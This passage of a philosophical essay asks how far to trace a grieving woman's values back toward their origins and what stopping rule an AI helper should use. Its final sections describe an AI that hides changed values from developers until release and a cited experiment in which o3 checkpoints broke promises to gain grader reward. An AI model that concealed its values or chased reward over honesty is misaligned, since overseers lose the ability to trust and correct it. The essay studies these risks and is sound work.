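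The woman would feel terrible about breaking a promise because she cares about keeping it, so her answer doesn't show that she keeps promises for the sake of her feelings. The helper could check this by offering her a pill that would make her certain she had kept every promise and make her forget she had taken it. If she wanted only the feeling, the pill would be as good as keeping her promises. If she refuses it, the helper should treat keeping promises as something she values for itself. She might answer differently about the sugar in her tea, since the pleasant taste may be all she wants from it.

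## Should the tracing stop at human needs or social functions?

The woman with the bowl might value keeping promises for its own sake and still be unable to say why promises matter. Someone else could suggest that when people keep promises, they can lend tools, leave their children with neighbours and make plans for next year. Several philosophers would trace values past the reasons a person happens to give, but stop at about this point, at a need that people have or at something a practice does for people who live together.

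### A remedy for failures of altruism

In *The Ethical Project* (2011), the philosopher Philip Kitcher argues that people invented ethics to solve a problem. His *Précis of The Ethical Project* (2012) starts with ancestors who lived much as chimpanzees and bonobos do. These animals can live in mixed groups because they are altruists some of the time. One animal notices what another wants and adjusts its own wishes to fit, without expecting anything in return. But often it fails to, perhaps because tempting food is nearby or because the other belongs to a rival coalition. Kitcher calls these lapses altruism failures. They lead to quarrels, and restoring peace takes a long time. Srinivasan mentions in her London Review of Books review of the book that chimpanzees spend up to six hours a day huddled together at tense times.

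Humans found a better remedy. They learned to stop themselves before causing trouble, and at least 50,000 years ago they began to agree on rules, probably first about sharing and violence. People obeyed partly because they feared punishment and partly because they feared unseen beings, such as gods, spirits and dead ancestors. If Kitcher is right, beliefs like the woman's belief in her grandmother's spirit once helped keep the peace.

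Kitcher regards ethics as a technology whose original function was to remedy altruism failures. He compares it to transport. Cars and aeroplanes took people to places they couldn't easily reach before, but they also created a need for road signs, inspections and driving lessons, so the technology acquired new functions. We can tell when transport improves without having a perfect system in mind. Ethics likewise makes progress when it performs its functions better. Kitcher then defines a moral statement as true if people would adopt the matching rule in a progressive change and keep it through all further progressive changes. He expects "it is right to tell the truth" to meet this test, because people will go on needing information from each other.

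One of Kitcher's examples of progress is the work of John Woolman, an eighteenth-century Quaker whose employer asked him to write out a contract for the sale of a slave. Woolman did so and felt uneasy. He became sure that slavery was wrong only after long discussions with other Quakers and with defenders of slavery. Kitcher finds no moment at which Woolman detected a moral fact in the way that Röntgen detected X-rays. Woolman started a conversation, and people came to see the neglect of slaves' wishes as an altruism failure.

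The tracing could continue past altruism failures, since remedying them reduced tension, less tension allowed people to cooperate more, and groups that cooperated presumably left more descendants. Kitcher (2012), in *Afterthoughts. Reply to Comments*, says that functions depend on problems, and that the tensions of early social life would have frustrated almost anyone, whatever they wanted. That is a good reason to stop before fitness, since hardly anyone in those groups was troubled by how many copies of their genes they would leave. But Kitcher's general notion of a function also covers problems that organisms face with little or no awareness of them, and failing to reproduce is surely one of those. So his notion doesn't exclude fitness unless he adds that the problems that matter here are the ones people can feel.

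### Treating the symptoms

Buchanan (2012), in *The Open-ended Normativity of the Ethical*, argues that Kitcher moves between two functions of ethics. One is to remedy altruism failures to avoid the tension they cause, and the other is to remedy them whether or not they cause tension. Suppose a chief takes a third of everyone's grain and flogs anyone who complains, so nobody complains. The chief has dealt with the tension but not the altruism failures. Kitcher counts this kind of rule as a distortion of ethics because it treats only the symptoms. Buchanan asks what entitles Kitcher to say this if people first adopted rules to get rid of the symptoms.

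Kitcher replies that in a small band everybody needed everybody else, so people could reduce the tension only by dealing with its source, as a doctor may have to treat an infection and not just the fever. This may be true of small bands, but Buchanan asks what happens once some people can safely ignore others, and we can't answer that from the history of small bands. A desire to respond to everyone's wishes even when peace doesn't require it already looks like a moral commitment.

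The function might instead be to keep people cooperating. Smith points out in *Function and Truth in Ethics* that people ignore vast amounts of human and animal pain without cooperating any less. On this view, relieving pain would be good only as far as cooperation requires, not wherever pain occurs. Women would be men's equals only to the extent that treating them as less would stop them from cooperating. Smith adds that men might even keep more of their power if everyone believed that women were simply equal, because women would then press less hard for change. Srinivasan's review makes a related complaint about Kitcher, who explains how people came to accept feminism by saying that women turned out to want public lives and that family life survived. Srinivasan objects that women should have equal rights because they are men's equals.

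Kitcher's critics also ask why an original function should bind anyone now. *Deus Ex Machina*, by O'Connor, Fulton and colleagues, accepts that we cannot abandon our whole moral tradition at once, but denies that this makes continuity with the tradition valuable in itself. We call the abolition of slavery progress because it fits the values we care about most, and we would still do so if we learned that it departed from the original function of ethics. A reviewer for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews lists other possible origins for our capacity to follow norms, such as helping people eat together without disgusting each other or protecting them from poisons and parasites. Even if archaeologists proved that the capacity began with table manners, we would not conclude that table manners matter more than slavery.

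In his reply to critics, Kitcher says he never meant to derive values from facts alone. People always start with some moral commitments, and history can give them good reasons to revise these. They may realise, for instance, that rich and poor countries now depend on each other much as members of a band once did. This reply makes his position more plausible, but it also means the original function gives people a reason to act only because they already care about something it served.

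### Ten valleys

Other philosophers justify a practice by a need that people have now. Matthieu Queloz calls their method "pragmatic genealogy" in *The Practical Origins of Ideas* (2021). In *Purity and Practical Reason*, Smyth (2023) names Edward Craig and Bernard Williams as the method's most prominent practitioners and says it arguably began with Hume, who applied it to property.

In *Knowledge and the State of Nature* (1990), Craig asks why people have a concept of knowledge at all. Everyone needs true beliefs about their surroundings, and other people are often in a better position to get them. Someone up a tree can see whether a tiger is coming. So people need a way to pick out good informants, and Craig thinks the concept of knowledge grew out of this need.

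Williams uses the method in *Truth and Truthfulness* (2002) to explain why people value telling the truth. Queloz's *When Genealogy Is Called For* (2021) divides such an explanation into two steps. The first is a deliberately simplified model, in which a few needs create a problem that a simple form of the practice would solve. The second adds further needs, including those of particular times and places, until the practice in the model resembles the one we have.

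Williams imagines a small society whose members share a language but have no writing. They need information to find food and avoid danger, and nobody can be everywhere at once, so they need to pool what they learn. For pooling to work, people must take care to get things right, which Williams calls Accuracy, and say what they believe, which he calls Sincerity.

To see the difficulty, suppose ten foragers each search a different valley every day. One of the valleys, a different one each day, contains ten portions of food, which spoil by nightfall. Nobody can eat more than two portions a day.

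| What finders do | Portions each person eats in ten days |
|---|---|
| Everyone tells the others | 10 |
| Everyone keeps quiet | 2 |
| One person keeps quiet and the rest tell | 11 for that person, 9 for each of the others |

These figures assume that each forager finds the food once in the ten days. The foragers would all be close to starving if nobody told the truth, yet each does slightly better as the only liar. If they valued sincerity only as a way to get fed, they would lie whenever they were alone with the food. So the group needs people who would tell the truth anyway because they would be ashamed to deceive their friends. Williams concludes that truthfulness can serve its function only if people value it for its own sake, and that it must also make sense to them alongside other things they value, such as loyalty and trust.

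Queloz calls this "self-effacing functionality" and contrasts it with queuing. People queue because it is a sensible way to decide who goes first, and they can keep that purpose in mind as they queue. Truthfulness works only if people are not always thinking about what it is for, but they can still know its function. Queloz (2024) argues in *Précis* that learning about this function can strengthen people's commitment by showing them that the unselfish part of the practice is not an accident or a trick.

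The second step adds history. Williams describes, for example, how some eighteenth-century writers came to demand that people be true to themselves as well as sincere towards others. The foragers had no need for that ideal, so a model that stopped with them would not explain it.

### Needs and causes

Nobody lived in the ten valleys, so the story cannot show how truthfulness arose. *Defending Genealogy as Conceptual Reverse-Engineering*, a later paper by Queloz, rejects a sharp choice between fiction and history because such accounts combine the two. The fictional part can still give people a reason to value truthfulness, because they share the foragers' needs. The woman with the bowl cannot test her own medicines or inspect the brakes on the bus, so she would lose a great deal that she wants if people stopped caring about the truth.

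A past cause gives her no reason to want honesty to survive. If she dislikes lying only because people who disliked it once left more children, that history doesn't make honesty more useful to her now. Her accidental copy lacks that history but needs an honest pharmacist just as much, so the copy has the same reason to want honesty to survive.

Needs can also disappear, and the reasons that depended on them disappear too. Queloz recommends changing the details of a model to find out when a practice would lose its point. If the foragers could see all ten valleys from their camp, they would not need honest reports about food.

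Miranda Fricker, who once used genealogies, now prefers to examine a clear present-day case directly. Her example, according to Queloz, is a person telling someone that he has wronged her, and she suggests that the point of blame is to bring his moral understanding into line with that person's. Queloz thinks this method misses some of what a genealogy can reveal. But if the method works even for blame, at least some practices can be justified by their point without any history.

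The story of the valleys also counts against one use of function-based translation. A translator who learned that sincerity is for pooling information might decide to preserve the pooling and let people lie whenever a lie wouldn't harm it. But once people reasoned this way, they could no longer rely on each other, and the pooling would suffer. The function of sincerity is therefore a reason to keep it as a final value. This argument applies only to values that have to be unconditional to be useful, and it gives the group a stronger reason than it gives a lone forager with ten portions of food.

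The woman could apply the method to her duty to the dead. People who are dying often want to be sure that someone will look after their children or carry out their wishes, and they can be sure only if the living keep promises even when nobody is left to complain. This need doesn't depend on whether spirits exist. It gives her a reason to keep her promises to her grandmother, but not to fill the bowl unless she promised that too.

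She might ask what the foragers need information for. Queloz's later book, *The Ethics of Conceptualization* (2025), argues that people's needs for concepts depend on their concerns as well as their abilities and circumstances. The foragers need information because they want to eat, and they want to eat partly because they want to go on living. Her questions can end there, or with whatever the foragers want to do with their lives. The questions would lead to fitness only for someone who wanted to live in order to leave descendants.

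### Ancient astronomy

If moral rules help people cooperate, some moral beliefs may be true descriptions of what cooperation requires. Sterelny and Fraser (2017) defend a version of this view in *Evolution and Moral Realism*. They say that moral truths are principles that would belong to a nearly ideal set of norms, one that would bring people large benefits from cooperation and share those benefits fairly enough for the arrangement to last. Such truths do not depend on anyone's opinion, because people can be wrong about which norms would have these effects.

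Sterelny and Fraser answer evolutionary debunking by arguing that moral thinking developed partly to track facts about what makes cooperation work. People who recognised these facts chose better partners and were more likely to be chosen themselves. Sterelny and Fraser say people still learn such facts by noticing how others feel about what they do, by seeing how life goes for neighbours with different norms, and because groups with better norms tend to do better than others.

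They compare moral beliefs to ancient astronomy, which held that the sun was a planet and the earth was not. Sailors and farmers could still find their way and predict the seasons, because their beliefs responded to what was really in the sky. If the relation between day length and the seasons had been different, they would have noticed. By contrast, burning witches did not save the crops, and nothing in people's beliefs about witches corresponded to anything that would have.

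According to Sterelny and Fraser, the theory vindicates morality only in part, because people hold moral beliefs for a mixture of reasons. They think people came to accept "Do not be cruel" partly because it is true, and it probably belongs to most good sets of norms. But people also use norms to tell who belongs to a group, and norms help people coordinate even when the norms are bad. Where men and women are forbidden to talk to each other, someone who ignores the rule will find it hard to get along with anybody. Powerful people also shape norms to suit themselves.

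As a stopping rule, this would have the woman keep the parts of her values that reflect the conditions of fair cooperation. It is more selective than a rule that keeps everything with a social function. She would still believe in keeping promises, but she would probably give up the feud that the spirit supposedly insisted on. The rule also doesn't depend on fitness, because Sterelny and Fraser measure success by what serves people's interests, which they point out can differ from reproductive success.

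But the rule doesn't support her fondness for her grandmother, who can no longer cooperate with anyone. It may also neglect people who never could. Buchanan objects to theories on which people matter morally only because they can help or harm others, and argues that such theories are incompatible with the idea of human rights. Sterelny and Fraser require that *almost* everyone have an incentive to cooperate. The bargain could exclude a person too ill to contribute or cause trouble and remain just as stable.

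### Wolves and elephant seals

In *Natural Goodness* (2001), Philippa Foot looks for a standard in the life of the human species as a whole. She begins with plants and animals. An oak needs deep roots to stay upright, so an oak with shallow roots is defective. Wolves hunt in packs, so something is wrong with a wolf that eats the kill without joining the hunt. We make these judgements by considering how members of a species live, and Foot argues that we judge human character in the same way. Humans need to be able to rely on each other's word to live well, so a person who breaks promises lightly has a defect too.

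One of her examples is close to the woman's situation. The explorer Nicholas Miklouho-Maclay had promised a servant never to photograph him. One day Maclay could have photographed the man while he slept, without him finding out, but he kept his promise. Foot thinks Maclay acted well, because people need a kind of trust that holds even when nobody would discover the breach.

William FitzPatrick had already raised a serious problem for such views in *Teleology and the Norms of Nature* (2000). Male elephant seals are huge and aggressive, and they fight each other for access to females. They sometimes crush pups as they fight, and most males never mate. Their size and aggression do little for their own well-being or for the good of the species. These traits exist because the winners spread their genes. FitzPatrick argues that the ultimate end of biological functions is the replication of genes,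 and that an organism's welfare matters only so far as it contributes to that end. If human goodness rested on functions like these, it would rest on something very close to fitness.

Foot had warned readers not to confuse her notion of function with the one in evolutionary biology. Calling a trait an adaptation is a claim about the history of the species, whereas she was interested in the part a trait plays in the lives of its present members. Micah Lott develops this reply in *Have Elephant Seals Refuted Aristotle?* (2012), arguing that evolutionary explanations cannot replace judgements about how a kind of creature lives. Describing how elephant seals feed, breed and raise their young is different from explaining how natural selection led them to live that way.

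This seems a good defence of the claim that a wolf can be a defective wolf whether or not its genes spread. Kitcher sees some kinship between his view and Foot's, but prefers Darwin's biology to Aristotle's. The reply leaves a difficulty about humans, though. Seals of one species live in much the same way, while people have lived as nomads, nuns, surgeons and pirates. Some things humans have done in nearly every period, such as making war, are typical but hardly good for that reason. A male lion that spared another male's cubs might be a defective lion, but nobody would think better of a stepfather for killing his stepchildren.

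Foot accepts that human good is not just survival and reproduction. She says, for example, that choosing to have no children does not make a person defective. Rosalind Hursthouse, who defends a similar theory, suggests that humans characteristically live in whatever way they can rightly see they have reason to. This explains why nuns and surgeons can both live well. But if the woman asks how a human being should treat her dead grandmother, the answer will depend on what she has reason to do, which is what she wanted to know.

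### Whose need counts?

Needs can conflict. In Kitcher's example, the first rules of ethics protected equal shares, but later rules encouraged people to develop special talents, which led to richer lives and also to inequality. He doesn't think progress requires every function to improve, or that improving any one of them is enough. He leaves people to weigh the gains and losses together, and says philosophers can only make proposals. Suppose the woman promised her grandmother never to sell the family house, and a cousin now needs the money for an operation. People need to be able to trust promises, and they need help when they are ill. She can understand both needs and still not know whether to sell the house.

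A group may also need something that is bad for one of its members. A family might have relied for generations on its youngest daughter to stay at home and look after the old people. Her devotion meets a real need, and a genealogy could show how well the custom works. That gives her relatives a reason to encourage her devotion, but she has a reason to accept the role only if she shares their concern or gets a fair return. She may not get one, because there may be nobody left to look after her when she is old. The ten foragers are in a better position, because each of them listens to reports on nine days out of ten.

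We often have to decide which of a practice's effects matter before we can say what it is for. The feud with the neighbours may have held the woman's family together as well as the bowl did, since people often grow closer when they have a common enemy. Families do need some loyalty, yet few people would say that the feud was for loyalty and that she should therefore preserve it or start another. They would look for a kinder way to meet the same need, because they already think that the neighbours matter too. For the same reason, it seems more natural to say that ethics is for responding to other people's wishes than to say that it is for keeping them quiet.

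So the woman cannot learn from these theories which needs to serve unless she brings some values of her own. She can still learn things from them that her own reasons leave out. Queloz suggests that genealogies help people revise their practices responsibly by revealing what depends on them. Perhaps two of her cousins always bring the rice for the bowl, and she has never thought of this as part of the custom. If she puts the bowl away without noticing their part in it, she may find after a few months that she hardly sees them.

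## What stopping rule should an AI use?

A friend who knew that the woman's cousins always bring the rice might mention it to her before she put the bowl away. An AI that advised millions of people could overlook something similar in thousands of homes, and a more powerful AI might rearrange a family's life without asking anyone. Whoever builds such a system has to decide how far it should trace people's values before it treats an answer as the value to preserve.

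In their working paper *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, the philosophers Dale and Saad (2024) ask a similar question, namely how evolutionary debunking arguments should affect the values people give to AIs. They distinguish four kinds of target (the values an AI's behaviour should match).

| Kind of target | What the AI would aim at for the woman | How a debunking argument could matter |
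|---|---|---|
| Psychological | What she wants, or would want if she knew more | She may want the AI to consider where her values came from |
| Procedural | Whatever some procedure selects, such as a family vote | It may affect who votes, or which way of voting seems fair |
| Direct normative | A stated moral aim, such as acting with compassion | It may rule out an aim or reduce its weight |
| Indirect normative | Whatever the true moral theory requires | It may cast doubt on the judgement that this is the right target |

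Developers who choose a psychological target, which only requires their AI to find out what people want, may still have to deal with the debate about debunking. People may want the AI to consider the best evidence about their values, or to defer to experts who would tell them to give some of those values up. With a procedural target, a debunking argument might be grounds for disqualifying voters whose preferences rest on an inherited hostility to outsiders, or for admitting new voters. Dale and Saad imagine a case in which humans refuse to count the preferences of digital minds only because of the kinds of cooperation that were open to our ancestors, and the refusal would then have lost its justification.

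A debunking argument can matter even if it doesn't fully convince anyone. Suppose an AI thinks it 60% likely that people have duties to the dead, and an argument lowers this to 45%. An AI that always follows the view it finds most likely will now ignore these duties, while one that weighs each view by its probability will give them three-quarters of their former weight.

Dale and Saad also think the right target may depend on what an AI can do. An assistant that affects only the woman can reasonably aim at what she wants, but a system that could shape humanity's whole future should not depend on one person's wishes.

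### Training an AI on debunking arguments

Suppose developers have chosen the right target and must now train an AI to aim at it. If they leave debunking arguments out of the training, the AI will probably come across them after its release and may change its values then. Deleting the arguments from its data wouldn't help much, because their premises also appear in discussions of many other topics. An AI that noticed the gap might conclude that somebody had hidden the arguments because they were good. But if the developers train it to accept every such argument, it may soon give up most of the values they wanted it to have.

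They could train it to accept only some of the arguments, but Dale and Saad describe several ways this could go wrong. An AI might learn to discount people's prejudice against other species because it comes from tribal instincts. It might then discount the importance of friends and family for the same reason, and tell the woman that her loyalty to her grandmother is a bias. An AI that preferred easy goals might look for arguments against its difficult ones. And if it had learned to distrust values with an unreliable source, it might notice that its own values came from humans, who often influence each other in ways that have nothing to do with truth.

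Such an AI might also hide its conclusions. If its developers would not release an AI with its new values, it has a reason to behave as though it still had the old ones. Or it might put off thinking about an argument until after its release, as a child in a strict religious home might put off exploring her doubts until she has moved out.

More examples might not solve these problems, because experts disagree about which debunking arguments work. Dale and Saad would rather the AI ask a human before doing anything high-stakes. They also point out that a wrong response to debunking arguments could make almost any powerful AI dangerous, while a correct response would not make a dangerous AI safe. So an AI should err on the side of changing its values too little, as long as people can correct it later.

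This advice is harder to follow in an ontological crisis. If a critic attacks the woman's belief in keeping promises, an AI can leave the belief alone. But once she learns there are no spirits, her wish to please one can't stay as it was. An AI that tried to change as little as possible might have her fill the bowl forever, as de Blanc's method would. An AI can instead leave the bowl, the house and the family's habits as they are until she has had time to think.

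### A parliament of AIs

To get this kind of caution, Dale and Saad suggest giving power to a parliament of AIs with different outlooks rather than to a single AI. The members vote on each proposal, and the parliament acts only if enough of them agree.

Dale and Saad propose an experiment to test this with three copies of GPT-4, which would argue respectively as a utilitarian, a deontologist and a defender of common-sense morality. The researchers would give them fabricated evidence that people's belief that early death is bad has evolutionary causes unconnected with any moral truth. The three would then vote on whether to kill someone in exchange for a slightly larger budget, and one vote against would prevent the killing. The person would not exist, but the AIs wouldn't know that. Dale and Saad report no results.

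The parliament helps only if its members make different mistakes. Suppose each of the three falls for one bad argument in ten. If their mistakes are independent, only one bad argument in 1,000 convinces all three. But copies of one model share most of their training. If half of the arguments that fool one member also fool the other two, one bad argument in 20 convinces all three.

Dale and Saad accept that the approach doesn't suit driving or combat, where doing nothing is dangerous too. Doing nothing is safe for the woman, but it may be all she gets, because a parliament can keep an AI from acting on a bad answer but doesn't itself supply a good one. If one member proposes tending the grave, another a weekly dinner and the third a fund for cousins, they will not agree and the bowl will stay where it is.

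### What would she accept if she knew more?

A helper could ask what the woman would want if she understood her situation better. This idea is called extrapolated volition, and Eliezer Yudkowsky developed a version of it for AI. Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* illustrates it with a friend who asks you for orange juice from the fridge. You find only lemonade and bring that, because you think your friend would want it if they knew what was in the fridge.

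Yudkowsky's version extends a person's thinking by supposing that they know more facts, have considered more arguments, and have more self-knowledge and somewhat more self-control. In one of Arbital's examples, someone campaigns to outlaw green shoes and believes they are doing it out of kindness. If they could see all their own emotions, they would find a lot of bitterness towards people who wear green shoes and would change their mind.

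Under this stopping rule, a helper keeps whichever answer the person would accept after such reflection. The rule resembles Street's constructivism, in which a person's reasons depend on the judgements they would reach by reflecting. It excludes fitness in nearly every case, because almost no one would accept it. It also covers things the woman's present reasons leave out. She has never thought about her cousins' part in the custom, but she might care about it as soon as she noticed it. She might also end the feud once she saw what it was doing to both families.

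Some ways of changing a person's mind shouldn't count. On Arbital's account, a pill that made you approve of murder would not make murder right. It would only make you want to do something wrong. Certain patterns of moving pixels might also change people's beliefs without giving them a reason to change them. So the helper should consider only arguments that the woman would regard as valid.

### Which better-informed woman?

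Critics of such theories argue that there may be no single answer to what a person would want if she knew more, because the answer might depend on, for example, the order in which she learns things. Suppose the woman will hear two arguments. The first is that people who honour their dead also take better care of the living, which persuades her only while she thinks that family deserves special treatment. The second is that nobody deserves special treatment, which persuades her only while she is unsure what she owes her grandmother. If she hears the argument about honouring the dead first, she becomes sure of her duty, so the other argument doesn't persuade her and she keeps tending the grave. If she hears them in the opposite order, she stops favouring her family, so the argument about the dead doesn't persuade her and she stops tending the grave.

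More information might not settle such differences. She can learn from the facts that there are no spirits and that her cousin needs an operation, but not how to weigh the cousin's health against a promise to her grandmother. A version of her that knew everything would also need a mind quite unlike hers, and might want things she couldn't understand. A child who will grow up to love strong coffee doesn't want any now, and it isn't obvious that the adult's tastes should decide what the child drinks.

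Asking her how she would like her views to develop may not be enough, because she may be conflicted about that too, and she could choose badly, for instance by asking never to hear anything against her family. The helper can't ask what kind of reflection she would choose after reflecting well without already knowing what reflecting well is. Her approval of the process afterwards isn't enough either, since people who join a cult often approve of how they came to join.

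These objections seem strong against the idea that a better-informed self could settle every question about what the woman should keep. They matter less if the helper uses endorsement mainly to rule things out. Different versions of her might disagree about the grave and the dinner, but hardly any would accept egg donation as a replacement for feeding her grandmother's spirit. Where they disagree, she may have nothing to discover about what she really wants, and she will have to choose.

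*Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology* proposes a definition of human values that doesn't start from hypothetical selves. An AI should take human values to be the preferences that evolution gave our species, such as a liking for flowers, honesty and mild weather, and should not trace them further back to the fitness they served. By the essay's own account, these preferences settle only some questions. Some tastes, such as the love of sugar, also no longer suit our surroundings. For the harmful ones that have no easy remedy, the proposal falls back on what people would want if they knew more, so it still relies partly on endorsement. A commenter objected that evolution also gave people tribalism and a taste for dominating others. An AI would therefore need some further reason to keep the woman's affection for her family but not her suspicion of the neighbours.

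### Someone who would choose fitness

A few people might accept fitness as their aim after careful reflection. Suppose a man understands Hamilton's rule, is overjoyed to learn of thirty children he had forgotten, and knows that nothing about his ancestors obliges him to want more. Under the endorsement rule, the helper should treat fitness as something he values, and might tell him how to become a sperm donor. The helper would still have to respect everyone else's interests, as it would if he wanted to own as much land as possible.

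His choice would not make fitness the point of anyone else's values. If one person in a hundred endorsed fitness, an AI that averaged everybody's aims might give it a weight of 1% in every decision, including what the woman does about the bowl. That would be a mistake, because the decision is hers. The man's case also doesn't show that a helper should trace every value to the end. Fitness is his aim because he accepts it, and he could have accepted it without tracing anything. If he changed his mind next year, the helper should stop treating fitness as his aim, even though his evolutionary history would be the same.

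### A procedure in five steps

The procedure below is for a helper whose client values something that turns out not to exist. It combines the ideas above, but none of the writers discussed here proposes it in this form, and nobody has tested it.

1. Label each link in the chain as a reason the person has, a psychological mechanism behind the value, or a piece of evolutionary history.
2. Starting from the thing that doesn't exist, go back only as far as the nearest link whose object does exist.
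3. Cross a link only if the person, knowing the relevant facts, accepts it as a reason.
4. Check the result against the person's judgements about particular cases.
5. If several candidates remain, ask the person to choose.

The woman fills the bowl to please the spirit, and she wants to please the spirit to keep faith with her grandmother. The helper labels both links as reasons. Children's tendency to become attached to whoever looks after them is a psychological mechanism, and its usefulness to their ancestors is evolutionary history. The helper can tell her about both, but it doesn't replace her love with the mechanism's evolutionary benefit.

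Next, the helper looks for something that exists. The spirit doesn't, but her grandmother did, and the grave, the recipes and the promises remain. So the helper stops at keeping faith with her grandmother, unless the woman says that this means nothing without someone to let down. In that case, it goes back to her fondness for her grandmother, which she felt before she made any mistake about spirits.

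The helper stops at the nearest link because every further step relies on another claim about what something was for. If it is right about each link 90% of the time, and its mistakes are independent, it gets three links in a row right about 73% of the time and six in a row about 53%.

Her cousins' visits are not yet one of her reasons. The helper should tell her that the visits depend on the bowl, and they become a reason if she says she cares about them. It should also check that her choices depend on the reasons she accepts.

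To test its answer, the helper could ask whether she would be content if the family met for dinner every week but never mentioned her grandmother, and whether she would tend the grave if nobody else knew. If she says no to the dinner and yes to the grave, she cares about her grandmother and not only about keeping the family together. If she gives the opposite answers, the helper has probably stopped at the wrong link and should try another that she accepts. She may still have to choose between the grave, the promises and the recipes, though she might well want all three.

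### Five rules and one bowl

The table compares the procedure with four other rules, including tracing with no limit.

| Rule | What replaces pleasing the spirit | The feud with the neighbours | The cousins who bring the rice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal reasons | Keeping faith with her grandmother, if she gives that as a reason | Ends if the spirit was her only reason for it | Nobody thinks of them |
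| Social function | A weekly family dinner | May continue, since it also unites the family | They come to dinner |
| Endorsement | Whatever she would accept if she knew more | Ends if she would reject it | They keep visiting if she would want that |
| No limit | Whatever best spreads her genes | Continues if it helps her relatives have children | They matter only for the genes they share with her |
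| The procedure | Keeping faith with her grandmother, in a way she chooses | Ends if the spirit was her only reason for it | The helper mentions them and asks |

The rules disagree most about the grandmother. A helper that looks for a social function or traces without limit has little reason to consider her now that she is dead. Under the other three rules, the woman may keep tending the grave even if nobody benefits. Helpers that look for a social function could also disagree about the feud. If they agree with Kitcher that ethics is for remedying failures of altruism, they would want to end it, but if they think the custom is for family unity, they might not.

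The procedure and the personal-reasons rule can also give different answers if she says only that she wants the spirit to be happy. The fourth step may then reveal that she misses her grandmother, which a helper that considers only her stated reasons would overlook.

Endorsement could take the helper much further. Suppose that after ten years of study the woman would decide that nobody owes the dead anything, and would give the money for the grave to a hospital. A helper that acted on her extrapolated views might send the money now. A helper following the procedure would explain the arguments if she wanted to hear them, and let her keep up the grave until they convinced her. If the arguments are good, some patients will go without treatment in the meantime, which is a real drawback of the procedure.

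### Where the procedure could fail

Mistakes matter more when the woman cannot undo them. She can take the bowl out of the cupboard again if the helper wrongly concludes that it meant nothing to her, but she may never get the family house back if the helper wrongly advises her to sell it. So the helper should have better evidence before it recommends anything permanent, and should sometimes advise her to wait. But questions take up her time, and she would find it annoying to be asked about every habit.

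The procedure relies on what she accepts, and a helper can influence that by how it asks. It might talk about lonely old people before suggesting the dinner, or describe the grave as a patch of grass. If its developers had rewarded it for making suggestions that people accept, it could learn to do this without anyone intending it. A second helper could offer her the same options in a different order and wording. If her answer changed, she would not yet have endorsed either option. But two helpers with the same training might share a bias, so she should probably talk to a cousin as well.

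The five steps also deal with only one person at a time. Suppose the family can afford only one of three things. The woman likes the grave best, then the dinner, then the fund. One cousin likes the dinner best, then the fund, then the grave. Another likes the fund best, then the grave, then the dinner. Two of the three prefer the grave to the dinner, two prefer the dinner to the fund, and two prefer the fund to the grave, so whatever the helper picks, a majority would rather have something else. Even if each of them has followed the procedure perfectly, they need some other way to decide, such as taking turns. If they argue about which way is fair, they may find that evolution has influenced their ideas of fairness too.

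### What is an AI's honesty for?

We can ask what an AI's values were for, just as we can with the woman's. Developers train many AIs by reinforcement learning, so the answers can end at training reward, much as the answers about human values seem to end at fitness. An AI that applied function-based translation to itself without limit would conclude that its honesty was for getting reward, and would lie whenever a lie earned more. Some AIs may come close to this without tracing anything. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, studied saved versions of OpenAI's o3 model from a training run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. They trained some copies on invented documents in which the model's grader, the automated process that scores it, rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty.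 They trained other copies on documents with these preferences reversed. Each copy then had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and completing a coding task. A version from late in the run broke the promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task, and 9% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. Beliefs about the grader affected the later version's behavior much more, though the experiment doesn't show whether the model wanted reward for its own sake or as a means to something else.

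The parallel with evolution fails in at least two ways. First, our ancestors had no concept of fitness, but a language model can learn about graders and aim to please them. Training could also produce AIs with a mixture of narrower motives that together earn high reward, as *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* describes. Those AIs would be more like adaptation-executers. Second, unlike natural selection, developers intend something and can test whether they have achieved it. They may fail, and Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* warns that removing the AIs that visibly seek reward may leave others that are harder to detect. But the question about honesty still has an answer that the developers intended, which is that they wanted people to be able to rely on what the AI tells them and used reward to encourage that. If the woman asks whether there are spirits, the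 AI should tell her the truth, even if it expects a grader to prefer a comforting lie.
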